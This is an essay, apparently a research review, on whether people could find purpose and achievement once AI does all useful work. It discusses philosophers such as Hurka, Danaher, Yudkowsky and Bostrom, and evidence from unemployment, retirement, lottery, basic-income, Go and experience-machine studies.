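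Hurka finds a second source of value in the player's attitude. A professional golfer who cares only about money accepts the rules because he can't earn a living from golf without them. He is still playing golf, but an amateur accepts the rules partly *because* they make the game hard. If difficulty is good, Hurka argues, loving it for its own sake is a further good, just as it is good to be pleased by another person's happiness. Near the end of the sixth game of the 1975 World Series, Pete Rose, a baseball player notorious for how much he wanted to win, told the other team's coach that, win or lose, they were in the greatest game ever played. His team lost, and he said much the same afterwards.

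Hurka doesn't think games are the supreme good, and he concedes that a goal that matters adds value. Freeing a nation from oppression, he says, is better in itself than winning an equally difficult chess tournament. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who spends his life working to preserve Venice. If Venice survives because of his efforts, even after he is dead, his life has gone better than if the city had sunk. People in Suits's Utopia could go through the motions of farming or medicine, but they would never feed or cure anyone, so they would miss this good.

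The utopians were therefore right that something was missing, but wrong to think they had little worth living for. Hurka thinks a Utopia without useful work could still be better on balance than any world that needs it. People who would otherwise have been ill would surely prefer it.

In *Games and the Good Life*, John Tasioulas says the main good in games is play rather than achievement. He thinks success in a game is worth something only if playing the game is already good for some other reason, usually that it is play. This view fits a child's game of tag better than Hurka's theory does, since tag isn't very complex. It fits some champions less well. Andre Agassi won eight grand slam tennis titles but wrote in his autobiography that he hated tennis, and it seems harsh to say that his wins were worth little because he hated it. Hurka and Tasioulas disagree less about Utopia, where nobody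 has to play for a living.

### Danaher's case for withdrawal

Danaher, who wrote about the achievement gap with Nyholm, recommends a life of games. *Automation and Utopia* (Danaher, 2019) presents a world without work as a possible utopia, and in the chapter *In Defence of the Post-Work Future* (2019) he argues for withdrawing into games. The chapter begins with the hikikomori, roughly half a million young Japanese who have shut themselves in their homes. Danaher doesn't want to make light of what may be a serious mental illness, but he thinks they may be partly right to withdraw from economic life.

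He accepts that many people like their jobs. But he argues that while taking a job makes sense for each person, the result is bad for most of them when everyone does it. Employers gain arbitrary power over their staff, jobs become less secure, and people spend their free time worrying about staying employable. He expects technology to make all this worse.

Danaher thinks machines that could abolish bad jobs would probably also take over scientific discovery and the relief of suffering. He used to think people could keep up by enhancing themselves with technology. He now considers this risky, because the enhancements may not arrive in time, and if they succeeded they might pull everyone back into work. So he would leave useful goals to machines and have people devote themselves to family, friends and games.

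He extends Suits's definition by requiring that a game be trivial, meaning that it serves no larger purpose. This lets him reject the historian Yuval Noah Harari's claim that religion and consumerism are already games in which people score points. Believers don't think what they are doing is trivial. A pointless office job isn't a game either, because people need the salary. But he insists that much of what happens inside a trivial game is real, including the skills players develop, the friends they make and the pain they feel when they lose.

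Danaher argues that economic pressure distorts the work of craftspeople, who may have to cut corners to meet a deadline, and that a world of games would remove this pressure. That is true, but craft is an awkward example for him because he thinks games must be trivial. A joint in a chair is good partly because the chair will hold someone up. If the maker's family sit on the chair every day, it serves a purpose, even though a machine would have made a better chair. Danaher would do better to drop the requirement that games be trivial, since people can face unnecessary obstacles on the way to something useful.

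### Yudkowsky's proposals for real challenge

Eliezer Yudkowsky, best known for warning that AI may kill everyone, also wrote Fun Theory, a series of essays on what would make a very good future worth living in. One of them, *High Challenge*, begins with the familiar prophecy that machines will do all the work and people will play computer games. Games take effort, so people will want programs to help them through the hard parts, and it would be simpler to make the games easy to begin with. The prophecy ends with someone staring forever at a screen that says "YOU WIN".

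He argues that people value some things as processes and others as results. Someone who had spent twenty years trying to cure cancer should still take a cure that an alien offered her for thirty dollars. But a goal that one can finish can't give life meaning indefinitely. For that, people need activities that are good to pursue as well as good to complete. He thinks a race is worth running only if the other runners are real, the runner could lose, and she relies on her own skill and willpower.

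*Free to Optimize* asks how a superintelligence could help people without spoiling this. In one example, an AI has the goal of ensuring that a woman ends up with at least $1 million. It predicts that she will earn $999,750, so it gives her $250. She seems to have earned nearly all of her money, but the AI would have given her the whole $1 million if she had done nothing, so her work made no difference to the total. A second AI gives her $1 million and leaves her alone.

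| What she earns | Total if the AI tops her up to $1 million | Total if the AI gives her $1 million and leaves |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $500,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,500,000 |
| $999,750 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 |

The second AI is far more generous but interferes less, because every dollar she earns still adds to what she has. The same distinction applies to achievement. If a guide quietly corrected a climber's every misstep, she would be certain to reach the summit but would have nothing left to achieve, however hard she worked. Giving all climbers better boots would help them a great deal without taking the achievement away from them.

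Yudkowsky therefore suggests that a superintelligence should give people a nicer world with stable rules that they can understand, and then stay out of it. People know that gravity has no exceptions, so they learn to build better aeroplanes instead of praying to it. A reader of the essay objected that rules good enough to protect people might be so complicated that they would amount to an intelligence. Whoever wrote the rules would also decide how hard everyone's life should be. But the proposal shows how machines could remove disease and famine without running people's lives.

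*Amputation of Destiny* applies these ideas to the Culture, the society in Iain M. Banks's science-fiction novels. Its people live in luxury for about four hundred years alongside superintelligent machines called Minds. They play very complicated games, but Yudkowsky complains that these have no lasting consequences in the players' lives. They also do good works among less advanced civilisations, which the Minds could do better and faster. He compares the Culture's people to the four children in C. S. Lewis's Narnia, who play only a small part in the lion Aslan's defeat of the White Witch. He thinks token roles can't supply meaning, so either the superintelligences should stay out of human affairs or the people who live alongside them should have a different emotional makeup.

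Yudkowsky would also let people gradually become more intelligent themselves and decide what sort of future to create. This is more ambitious than Danaher's retreat into games, and it gives people one task with very large consequences. But a superintelligence would still have to step in for some things, since Yudkowsky himself would accept a cancer cure from one.

### The purposes Bostrom thinks survive

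Bostrom compares the things people have to do, such as earning the rent and brushing their teeth, to an insect's outer skeleton, which holds the soft parts in shape. In Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), he asks what would give lives a shape once these necessities were gone. He is optimistic, but he thinks people might have to give up some values or rethink them fairly fundamentally.

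Bostrom answers that, besides pleasure and the contemplation of beauty or truth, utopians could have what he calls artificial purpose by setting themselves arbitrary goals, as golfers do. The Independent reports that he also includes "sociocultural entanglement", such as looking after someone you love or making them a gift by hand to express your feelings for them. He also talks about quiet values, which more urgent concerns now drown out. The Cognitive Revolution's *The Path to Utopia* gives honouring ancestors and upholding traditions as examples.

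In a game, people rule out easier methods for the sake of the challenge, but obligations to other people and to tradition can require them to do the work themselves. Suppose a man promised his dying mother that he would look after her garden. A robot would keep the roses healthier, but leaving all the work to it would break his promise. He rules out the robot because he promised to do the work himself, not because he likes a challenge. His purpose is therefore not artificial, and no machine can fulfil it for him.

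Some traditions also demand a lot of skill. Many Muslims spend years memorizing the whole Quran, although printed copies and recordings are easy to find. If a machine could write the text into someone's memory, their community would have to decide whether that counted, and it might well say no.

How far this helps depends on the person. Someone with no living relatives and no religion would have fewer such obligations than the man with the garden. Traditions can also lapse, as the dialects of Val Camonica did. And many people's ancestors worked hard so that their descendants wouldn't have to.

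Bostrom also considers creating needs on purpose. One person could pledge to be sad unless a friend climbs Everest, so that the friend has to climb it to spare her. Astral Codex Ten finds this a little gimmicky, and it has the same fault as the firefighter who starts his own fires. Astral Codex Ten suggests a sporting competition as a more natural version. A goalkeeper who stays at home lets down ten teammates, who can't replace her with a robot if the rules require a human. They need her because they want to play football together, and nobody had to make themselves miserable to create that need.

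### Does it matter that one can always opt out?

Someone who sets herself a challenge knows that she could get the result without it. Summarizing the problem as Bostrom presents it, Udell writes in *David Udell's Shortform* that once a machine can install knowledge painlessly, studying is "just masochism".

Bostrom answers by including the permitted means in the goal. A golfer's goal is to get the ball into the hole using a club, so the offer to carry it there doesn't help her. Similarly, if Chu's goal is to work the theorem out herself, the machine's proof doesn't help her.

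Chosen challenges can replace needed work when people enjoy or admire the activity for its own sake. The idea would be much less convincing for redecorating a kitchen, which many people do only because they want a nicer kitchen. They could turn redecorating into a game, but that would be a new hobby and wouldn't preserve their original reason for doing it.

A skier with a satellite phone is still in a different position from Scott, who died with his companions on the way back from the Pole, because she can call for a plane whenever she has had enough. Having the phone doesn't make her less skilled, and it may make the journey a greater test of her will, because she has to decide again every morning to go on. But she can't have the experience of going on because she must. She could ask the machines to ignore her calls for a month, but few people would want them to do so if she broke a leg.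 This is a real loss, but mountaineers already accept it whenever they carry a radio.

### Will it feel real enough?

Suits's utopians were troubled because they felt that nothing they did mattered, not because they could opt out. Pete Rose shows that people can care intensely about a game while knowing that it is only a game, but he was also a professional with a salary and a national audience. A utopian who had just invented her own sport would have more trouble taking it seriously.

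The best answer is that people seldom invent stakes alone. A chess player has rivals, teachers and a history of famous games that she didn't choose, and her reputation among other players lasts for years. This also partly answers Yudkowsky's complaint about the Culture, since a long rivalry can change the course of both players' lives. But it doesn't make the game useful, and Hurka agrees with those who feel that something is missing for that reason.

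The alternative is to keep some useful tasks for people by restricting machines. Tasioulas (2024), in *Work and Play in the Shadow of AI*, doubts that this would work. He defines achievement as meeting difficult challenges "for a worthwhile end", and thinks it is the main good in work apart from pay. But people in protected jobs would know that a machine could do the same work far more efficiently, and they might keep feeling that their work was pointless. He compares them to workers in the unnecessary jobs that the Soviet government created. Suits's utopians escaped this feeling only because they forgot why they had banned the machines.

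This is a strong objection to protecting jobs in order to keep people busy, but a society can restrict machines for other reasons. Juries are slow, and a machine might one day reach more accurate verdicts. A society could still keep juries because it wanted citizens to judge one another, and a juror who agreed with that reason wouldn't think her work was pointless. Yudkowsky's wish that people should decide their own future is similar. If a machine decided for them, they wouldn't get what they wanted, however good the decision was. Most jobs, including roofing, are not like this.

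Some people also dislike games. A reader of *High Challenge* who had given up online games pointed out that games treat as cheating the kind of extraordinarily efficient method that would count as an invention in real life. That is a serious loss for someone whose talent is finding shortcuts. Games do leave some room for invention, as when Dick Fosbury won the 1968 Olympic high jump by going over the bar backwards, which the rules allowed. But rule-makers can always ban the next new technique, and nobody can do that to an inventor who finds a cheaper way to make steel.

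Suits's definition covers far more than sport and board games, so someone who hates competition or dislikes rules and scores might be happy with carpentry, old-fashioned farming or solving problems that machines have already solved. But this breadth doesn't help a nurse who never wanted a challenge and only wanted to be useful. Changing her emotional makeup, as Yudkowsky suggests, would remove her frustration, but she might not want to become someone who no longer minded.

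### Understanding, friendship and character

Chu might do better to look at goods that don't depend on obstacles. Understanding is the simplest example, because someone who learns why a theorem is true gains something even if learning it was easy. Hurka scores knowledge as he scores achievement, so knowing a principle and the many facts it explains is worth more than knowing the same number of unconnected facts. The effort spent learning them doesn't affect the score. With a machine to explain them, Chu could understand many more theorems than she could have proved in a lifetime.

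Friendship depends on what people do, but what they do doesn't have to be difficult. Two friends who cook together don't need a rule against a machine that makes any dish on request, because they can eat its food and spend the evening talking. But friends often become close by going through something difficult together, and a safer world would offer fewer occasions for that. Chosen challenges could help, since people who ski to the Pole together rely on one another for weeks.

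Forming one's own character is harder to classify. Today, a person who wants to be more patient has to practise for years. If technology could make her patient overnight, practising would look like another game. But she would still have to decide what sort of person to become. Hurka cites Nietzsche's view that the one thing needed is to give style to one's character, so that a single taste unites its parts. A machine could give her a perfectly unified character, but the taste that unified it would be hers only if she had chosen it. Having so many characters to choose from would make the choice harder than it is now, and she would have to make it with the character she already had.

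## How do people fare when they no longer have to strive?

These arguments are mostly about imaginary people. Bradford expects the inhabitants of her utopia to look for challenges, and Suits expects his to grow unhappy with their games. Researchers have studied real people who no longer had to make the same effort because a factory closed, they started receiving a pension, they won the lottery, or a machine surpassed them. In each case something else also affected the result, and it is hard to tell how much.

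### People who lose their jobs

The textile factory that supported Marienthal, a village near Vienna, closed in 1929 and 1930. Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel led a study of the village, published as *Marienthal* in 1933. About three-quarters of the village's 478 families were living on unemployment relief. Although people had far more time to read and the library had stopped charging for loans, borrowing fell by about half between 1929 and 1931. Men walked slowly down the main street, stopping often, and many no longer carried a watch. One man, asked to record his day hour by hour, could say of the late morning only that midday had come round.

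The women's days stayed more structured. They still had households to run on very little money, and the researchers considered them unpaid rather than unemployed. This is what we would expect if it is good for people to be needed. But the women also had things to do at fixed times, and that alone may have kept their days structured.

Poverty is the obvious confounder. Relief in Marienthal was meagre and eventually ran out, and hungry, frightened people may not feel like reading. But nobody there could have felt ashamed of being the only one out of work, so the village is closer than most cases to a whole community losing its work at once.

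Jahoda later argued that a job gives people five things besides pay: a structure for the day, contact with people outside the family, a share in a collective purpose, status, and regular activity. Only the collective purpose seems to depend on someone needing the work, and even that may not. A choir that rehearses weekly for a concert, for example, could provide most of these things.

Later studies helped separate the effects of unemployment from those of poverty by following the same people for years and accounting for changes in their income. In *Why Are the Unemployed So Unhappy?*, Winkelmann and Winkelmann (1998) used a German panel survey and found that when men lost their jobs, their life satisfaction fell by much more than the loss of income could explain. In *Unemployment Alters the Set Point for Life Satisfaction*, Lucas and colleagues (2004) followed more than 24,000 Germans over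 15 years and found that, on average, people who had been unemployed did not fully regain their earlier satisfaction even after they found new jobs. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) list other non-economic effects of job loss, including poorer health, lower self-esteem, less involvement in the community and a higher chance of divorce and suicide.

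So unemployed people miss more than money, but they may be missing respect rather than work. Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2014) separated the two in *Changing Identity* by studying Germans who went straight from long-term unemployment into retirement. These people had no job before or after retiring, so their days can't have changed much, yet their life satisfaction rose. The most likely explanation is that they no longer felt they ought to be working.

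This is encouraging for a post-instrumental world, where nobody would expect anyone to work. But someone who stops feeling like a failure could still miss being useful, so shame may not have been the whole problem.

### People who retire

Retired people usually have an income, and few people think less of them for not working. Even so, in a survey of 558 people in Hawaii whose average age was 60, Best and Hill (2020, *What Is the Purpose in Retiring?*) found that fully retired people reported a weaker sense of purpose than those still working. Partly retired people did not differ from the workers. *Does Being Active Mean Being Purposeful in Older Adulthood?* (2020) reports that purpose also declined more steeply over time among retired people, though the decline was smaller for retirees with more leisure activities.

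These comparisons could easily mislead. Best and Hill point out that some people retire because of illness, cognitive decline or pressure from others, any of which could weaken their sense of purpose even if they kept working. The benefit of leisure is similarly uncertain, because people who are healthy and have many plans find it easier to take up activities.

Yemiscigil, Powdthavee and Whillans (2021) tried to avoid the problem in *The Effects of Retirement on Sense of Purpose in Life*, using a nationally representative panel of 8,113 American adults. The US Social Security system gives people financial incentives to retire at some ages rather than others. These incentives lead some people to retire who would otherwise have kept working, but they shouldn't change anyone's sense of purpose directly. If purpose changes with the retirements that the incentives cause, the change is probably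 an effect of retiring. Economists call this an instrumental-variable design, and it works only if the incentives affect purpose in no other way.

Yemiscigil and colleagues found that retirement caused a sizable increase in purpose. The increase came mainly from people of lower socioeconomic status who had left dissatisfying jobs. According to *Purpose in Life in Older Adults*, a systematic review, the same data show the usual negative correlation between retirement and purpose until the analysis accounts for why people retire, and the benefit appears especially in the early years of retirement.

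This is good evidence for Lederman's reply to the hardline pessimists, that they forget how bad most work is. But the design mainly measures the effect on people who would retire for a financial incentive. It largely leaves out the sort of person the pessimists have in mind, such as a surgeon who loves operating and would carry on until 75 whatever her pension.

Researchers have interviewed people like her. *Technological Change in the Retirement Transition and the Implications for Cybersecurity Vulnerability* is mainly about how safely older people use computers, but the researchers also asked participants how it felt to stop work. Some felt they no longer had a place in society, and others felt guilty that they were no longer usefully employed. A retired nurse said, "It's not being a nurse anymore, I find that quite odd." Another participant had disliked the last few years of the job and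 had never been proud of the role, so giving it up wasn't much of a loss.

Retirees also have careers behind them. The nurse can look back on the patients she treated, unlike someone who was never needed. Many retired people are still needed, by a grandchild who has to be picked up from school or a husband who can't manage the stairs. Some may be more useful than when they were working, particularly if the job was pointless. A rise in purpose after retirement therefore shows that people can do without paid work, the loss Bostrom calls shallow redundancy, but it is weak evidence about how they would cope with deep redundancy.

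### People who come into money

People with enough money can choose whether to keep working. Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020), in *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, surveyed 3,362 Swedish lottery players between 5 and 22 years after a draw. They compared players within groups in which chance alone decided who won how much, so the winners should have differed from the others only in the prize. They published their analysis plan before they saw any answers, which stopped them from picking the most striking results afterwards.

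For each $100,000 won, after tax:

| Outcome | Effect, in standard deviations | Clearly different from zero? |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with personal finances | +0.067 | Yes |
| Overall life satisfaction | +0.037 | Yes |
| Happiness | +0.016 | No |
| Mental health | +0.013 | No |

These effects are small. An extra $100,000 in winnings raised life satisfaction by about 0.07 of a point on the survey's scale from 0 to 10. But the increase showed no sign of fading, even among people who had won more than a decade earlier. Most of it seems to have come from feeling financially secure, since the effect shrank by 73 per cent when the researchers accounted for satisfaction with finances.

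Lottery winners cut back their work only modestly, and most of them couldn't have cut back much more. Lindqvist and colleagues calculate that $100,000 would pay about $6,000 a year for 20 years. The players had been earning about $35,000 a year on average, so replacing a typical salary for that long would take a prize of around $600,000. Only 95 of the 3,362 players won at least that much. The study is excellent evidence about wealth, but it includes too few people whose prize would have let them give up work for good to show whether people fare worse when they no longer have to work.

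The study also doesn't compare how satisfied people were with their work, which would be the most useful comparison here. The survey asked about this, but half of the respondents left the question blank, probably because they had retired, so the researchers excluded it from their analysis of different areas of life. Winners seemed slightly more satisfied with their spare time, though that result could be due to chance.

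Even lottery winners who win too little to retire can go down to four days a week or take a long unpaid holiday, but on average winners cut back only a little. They may have liked their jobs, wanted more money, or not wanted to be the only person on their street at home on a weekday. The last possibility matters because lottery winners live among people who still work. Their friends are busy all day, and if they go in to work, colleagues and customers need them.

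The OpenResearch trial in the United States gave money to people with low incomes. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports that two charities paid 1,000 randomly chosen people $1,000 a month for three years, with no conditions, and paid another 2,000 people $50 a month for comparison. Participants were aged 21 to 40 and lived in Texas or Illinois. Their household income had averaged about $29,900 a year, so the larger payment raised it by about 40 per cent.

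People who got $1,000 a month were 3.9 percentage points less likely than the comparison group to take part in the labour market, and they worked one to two hours a week less on average. Their partners cut their hours by about as much. For each dollar a household received, its other income fell by about 29 cents. This effect is moderate and may not hold for every scheme. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026), a review from the American Enterprise Institute, found that across 30 randomized trials the payments raised the share of people in work by 0.8 points on average. But only four of those trials paid 500 or more people, so many of the individual results must be very uncertain.

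How people used the extra hours matters more for the argument about chosen challenges. They mostly spent them on leisure, along with a little more driving and sorting out their finances. Vivalt and colleagues can rule out even small increases in exercise, childcare or self-improvement. Recipients became more interested in starting a business but were no more likely to start one. Younger recipients may have spent more time in education, though that result is only suggestive.

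The people in this trial don't much resemble Bradford's utopians, who set themselves difficult projects as soon as they have the time. The comparison is a little unfair to her, since one or two hours a week is not enough to learn the cello, and tired parents on low incomes may reasonably want to rest. "Leisure" can also include difficult things, such as a hard video game or a weekly football match. But the trial gives no support to the idea that people automatically take up challenges when they are under less pressure.

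The effect on well-being was also disappointing. Recipients were better off on every measure in the first year, but by the second year the benefit had shrunk and was no longer statistically significant. By the end, their scores were slightly, though not significantly, lower than the comparison group's. Vivalt and colleagues suggest people got used to the money, which may be right, although the Swedish winners didn't get used to theirs. Recipients in the trial also knew the payments would soon stop, which could have worried them more as the date approached.

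One finding seems to count in favour of work. *New Research*, a page by Sarah Miller, one of the economists who ran the trial, mentions some evidence that recipients came to see work as more important for individuals and for society. They may have found free time less satisfying than they had hoped, or they may have wanted to show that they weren't living off handouts. They also still needed to work, since someone with a family can't live on $12,000 a year. Pathways to Work, a US government database of such studies, records that 57 per cent of the participants were parents, who had children to care for regardless of the money.

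### People whom machines already beat

In Go, machines have outplayed everyone for a decade, and a good record exists of how the players responded. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, taking the first 60 moves of each game. They used a program called KataGo, which plays better than any human, to estimate each player's chance of winning after the move he made and after the move the program would have made. They then scored the move:

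quality = 100 − (chance of winning after the program's move − chance of winning after the player's move)

A move as good as the program's scores 100, and a move that throws away 5 percentage points scores 95.

Go players' scores had barely improved for 66 years. After AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016 and superhuman programs became available the following year, the scores rose by about 0.6 percentage points per move. Each player makes about 30 of the first 60 moves, so if the gains simply added up, a player who had improved this much would gain about 18 percentage points against his former self by move 60.

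The players also became more adventurous. Shin and colleagues identified the first move in each game that produced a sequence not seen in any earlier recorded game. Before the programs, these novel moves were about 0.6 of a point worse than other moves, so trying something new was usually a mistake. Afterwards the gap almost disappeared, and players began to make novel moves earlier in the game.

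Professionals must have learned something about Go that they could use for themselves, rather than only memorizing the program's moves. Shin and colleagues tested this in several ways. They removed every move that matched the program's own choice, about 40 per cent of the total, and the rest had still improved. Quality also rose in the middle of their 60-move window, where nearly always nobody has seen the position before. University at Albany's *AI Shapes Human Decision Making in Go* describes a separate study of nearly 750,000 moves, which also found that professionals made better decisions when they used strategies suggested by AI.

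These results support Karlan's view that people can use better machines to improve their own skill, but they don't show how the players felt. We can't tell from the quality of a move whether the player found it exciting or felt like a student copying out the answers. The data also describe only the players who carried on. After the 2016 match, Sedol said that "AlphaGo made me realize that I must study Go more", and three years later he retired in despair.

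Chess players have had longer to adjust. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and 25 years later the website Chess.com announced that it had 100 million members, meaning accounts rather than active players. The internet, the pandemic and a popular television drama all helped the site grow. Membership might have been higher still without chess computers, though it's hard to believe they put many people off.

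The popularity of chess shows that people will go on doing something that a machine does better. Chess players protect their game by keeping machines out of it. Websites ban people who use a program during a game, and average players face other average players, so either might win. But the popularity of chess doesn't show whether the game would be enough for people who had nothing more useful to do. Most players spend their day doing something else, and a nurse who plays three quick games after work doesn't need chess to make her life worthwhile. Even the professionals, who do build their lives around chess, earn a living from it.

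### The jobs that AI is reaching

If AI took over only the jobs people dislike, the retirement study would be very good news. O'Neill and colleagues tested whether this is likely by comparing 417 occupations. Using a survey of 2.7 million workers, they rated how good each job was by averaging the share of its workers who were satisfied with it and the share who thought it made the world a better place. They then compared these ratings with two estimates of each job's exposure to automation, one from 2013 and one from 2023.

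| | 2013 estimate | 2023 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted score for a job with no exposure | 70% | 60% |
| Predicted score for a job with full exposure | 53% | 64% |
| Share of the variation between jobs that exposure explains | 27% | 1% |

In 2013, machines seemed likely to take over mostly work that people found unsatisfying or pointless. Ten years later that pattern had gone. O'Neill and colleagues say the relationship weakens or even reverses, but it explains just 1 per cent of the variation, which is close to no relationship. Generative AI, which produces text and images, seems to threaten good and bad jobs about equally. That is still a big change for teachers, therapists and senior executives, whose work had looked fairly safe.

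The 2013 figures give the probability that computers could take over a job, whereas the 2023 figures give the share of its tasks that a language model, with suitable software, could help a person do in half the time or less without loss of quality. A teacher who plans her lessons in half the time hasn't lost her job and may like it better. The survey of workers dates from 2013 to 2015, so it can't show how anyone feels about working with AI.

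People can also feel very differently about different parts of the same job. *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?* (Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues, 2026) asked 202 American workers about 171 tasks they knew well. One nurse found ordering and interpreting diagnostic tests highly purposeful, but recording vital signs less meaningful. The researchers scored each task on how pointless, unnecessary or embarrassing it felt, and asked how much the worker wanted AI to do it completely. When a task's score was one standard deviation higher, the wish to hand it over was 0.39 points higher on a five-point scale.

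So workers would like machines to take the pointless tasks and leave them the rest. Whether they get this depends mainly on what the machines do well and what employers want to pay for. Ghia and colleagues cite earlier research which found that the tasks most exposed to AI were often those workers associated with creativity, agency and positive feelings. If that is typical, many people will lose the part of the job they liked. The nurse, for example, might be left taking temperatures while the machine interprets the tests.

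There is very little good evidence about people this has already happened to. For a few months, Aidan Toner-Rodgers's paper *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024) seemed to provide some. It reported that materials scientists at a large company made many more discoveries after the company gave them an AI tool, but that 82 per cent of them became less satisfied with their work because the tool did the creative part. Newspapers and economists widely repeated the figure. In May 2025 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where Toner-Rodgers had been a student, announced that it had no confidence in the data, so the result is unreliable.

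The mathematicians of late 2026 are a real case, but reporters spoke to them within days or weeks of a shock, and many were also worried about jobs and grants. Interviewers in Marienthal would have learned much less if they had left two weeks after the factory closed.

### Why none of this is a post-instrumental world

All of these people lived in an economy that still ran on human work, even if they had stopped contributing to it.

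| Group | Did they still need to earn? | Did the people around them still have to work? | Did anyone still need them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Families in Marienthal | Yes, badly | Few had jobs in the village, but most people elsewhere did | Their families |
| Retired people | Usually not | Yes | Often a spouse or grandchildren |
| Lottery winners | Most did | Yes | Employers and families |
| Cash recipients | Yes | Yes | Employers and, for 57 per cent, children |
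| Chess and Go players | Yes, from the game or another job | Yes | Opponents, pupils and families |
| People in a post-instrumental world | No | No | Only someone who wanted a human in particular |

Poverty and shame make unemployment look worse than a comfortable life without work would be. Lottery winners and retired people may make such a life look better than it would be, because they may do well partly from knowing they can still be useful whenever they like. We can't rely on an average of the studies to cancel these errors, because nobody knows how large they are.

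The retirement study makes hardline pessimism harder to accept about the many people whose jobs are bad. If paid work were most people's main source of purpose, retiring should have weakened their sense of purpose, but it grew stronger among people who left dissatisfying jobs. This doesn't refute the pessimists, because a retired cleaner may have got her stronger sense of purpose from looking after her grandson.

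The evidence is less encouraging for the idea that people could rely on challenges they choose for themselves. In Marienthal and in the American trial, people with more time did not generally use it to develop their abilities. Go professionals did develop theirs, but they already had the training, rivals and tournaments that made the effort worthwhile. Perhaps people take up difficult things mainly when they already have a club to join, a teacher who expects progress and an event to prepare for. In that case, giving everyone an income and free time would not be enough, and a society without necessary work would also need to maintain its institutions for practice and competition.

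Nearly all these studies also measure how people feel or what they do with their time, and none measures whether their lives contain achievement. A contented winner who never attempts anything hard again would raise the average life satisfaction of the Swedish sample. If Bradford is right, the winner would still be missing something good, however high he rated his satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10.

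Finally, everyone in these studies grew up expecting to have to work. The men of Marienthal had arranged their days around the factory's hours since they left school, and a pensioner has spent 40 years working. If Keynes was right that later generations would learn to enjoy leisure, they would cope better than these studies suggest. But work may also have taught the people studied to persevere with hard things, and a child who never needed to do anything might find it harder to start.

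## What evidence about human values should be gathered?

The studies of pensioners, lottery winners and Go players measured what people felt or did, but none of them offered people achievement separately from the things that usually come with it. Suppose a woman who wants a garden can plant it herself or have a robot do it. The garden would look the same, she expects to enjoy the summer equally either way, and her neighbours will never learn who planted it. If she would still give something up to plant it herself, she probably values doing it for its own sake. To learn whether people value achievement in itself, researchers need to offer them choices as close to hers as possible.

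### Wanting something and being better off with it

She might prefer the robot now because her back hurts and she has never grown anything. After one summer with the robot and one without, she might want to do the planting herself. Even then, she could be wrong about whether planting would make her life go better.

A survey can find out what people want now, if they answer honestly. Researchers can also partly find out what people would want after informed reflection, by giving them facts, experience and time to argue, then asking again. But a survey can't show what is good for people. If everyone said that achievement was good in itself, a hedonist could accept the result and reply that everyone was mistaken. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* compares this to wealth. Most people value wealth, but it doesn't follow that those who don't are wrong.

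Research on what people would want after informed reflection is also research on well-being for desire theorists who think those things are good for them, but not for hedonists or objective-list theorists.

Surveys can still help indirectly. If a great many people value something for its own sake, the best explanation may be that it really is valuable. But this argument fails if habit or a wish for admiration explains their answers just as well, so much of the research would involve ruling out other explanations.

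Economists often prefer to infer what people value from what they choose. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, warns that choices will become less informative because AI systems can create or strengthen the wants they then satisfy. A record of what people chose before such systems became widespread would at least give later researchers a baseline.

### Testing the experience machine

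Nozick expected people to refuse his experience machine, and most do. But they may refuse because they prefer whatever life they already have, which psychologists call status quo bias. Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, describes students who were randomly given either a mug or a chocolate bar for filling in a survey. When offered the chance to swap, only about 10 per cent did. In a study of two groups of electricity customers with different combinations of price and reliability, about 60 per cent preferred the combination they already had, and 6 per cent preferred the other group's.

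De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, reversed the experience machine thought experiment. He asked students to imagine a stranger telling them that their whole life so far had taken place in the machine and offering to unplug them. One group heard nothing about their real life, a second heard that they were really in a maximum security prison, and a third heard that they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

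In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, Rowland (2017) objects that reversing the story also reverses the bias, because the machine becomes what people are used to. He describes Weijers's attempt to remove this bias with a scenario about a stranger called Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality. Nearly all his best experiences came from the machine. He must now choose one or the other for good, and he won't remember choosing. Rowland then ran his own version, in which Boris would be equally happy either way.

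In *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) asked people to imagine being offered a permanent place in an experience machine in 2062. In a second version, their family and friends had all accepted machines of their own, so staying in reality would no longer mean staying with them.

| Version of the story | People asked | Chose the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Nozick's original | 79 | 16% |
| Already in the machine, real life not described | 24 | 46% |
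| Already in the machine, really a prisoner | 24 | 87% |
| Already in the machine, really a millionaire | 24 | 50% |
| Boris, with the machine much more enjoyable | 82 | 54.5% |
| Boris, with both lives equally happy | 81 | 10% |
| An offer in 2062 | 140 | 42% |
| The same offer, with family and friends in their own machines | 101 | 68% |

De Brigard's groups were tiny, though his results are often taken as strong evidence of status quo bias. The difference between 46 and 50 per cent is one student. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions only that the share choosing reality fell to 13 per cent in the prison group, and a dislike of prison would explain much of that. The Chronicle of Higher Education's figures for the other two groups, where about half wanted to return to reality, are more informative.

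Weijers also tested intermediate versions between Nozick's story and Boris's. Tidying up irrelevant details raised the share choosing the machine by 16 percentage points. Asking about a stranger instead of oneself added 12 points, and splitting the stranger's life evenly between machine and reality added another 12. Only the last 12 points clearly come from removing the status quo, so status quo bias explains less of people's reluctance than one would infer from the headline figures.

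Rowland's result seems to show that nearly everyone cares about reality when happiness is equal. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the study badly flawed because Rowland didn't let people answer that the two lives were equally good. He did ask them to explain their choice, though, and only one of the 73 who chose reality said it made no difference. A more serious problem is that Boris would lose no happiness by choosing reality, so even someone who was nearly sure that only pleasure matters would pick it, in case reality matters too. To find out how much people care, researchers should ask how much happiness Boris ought to give up to live in the real world.

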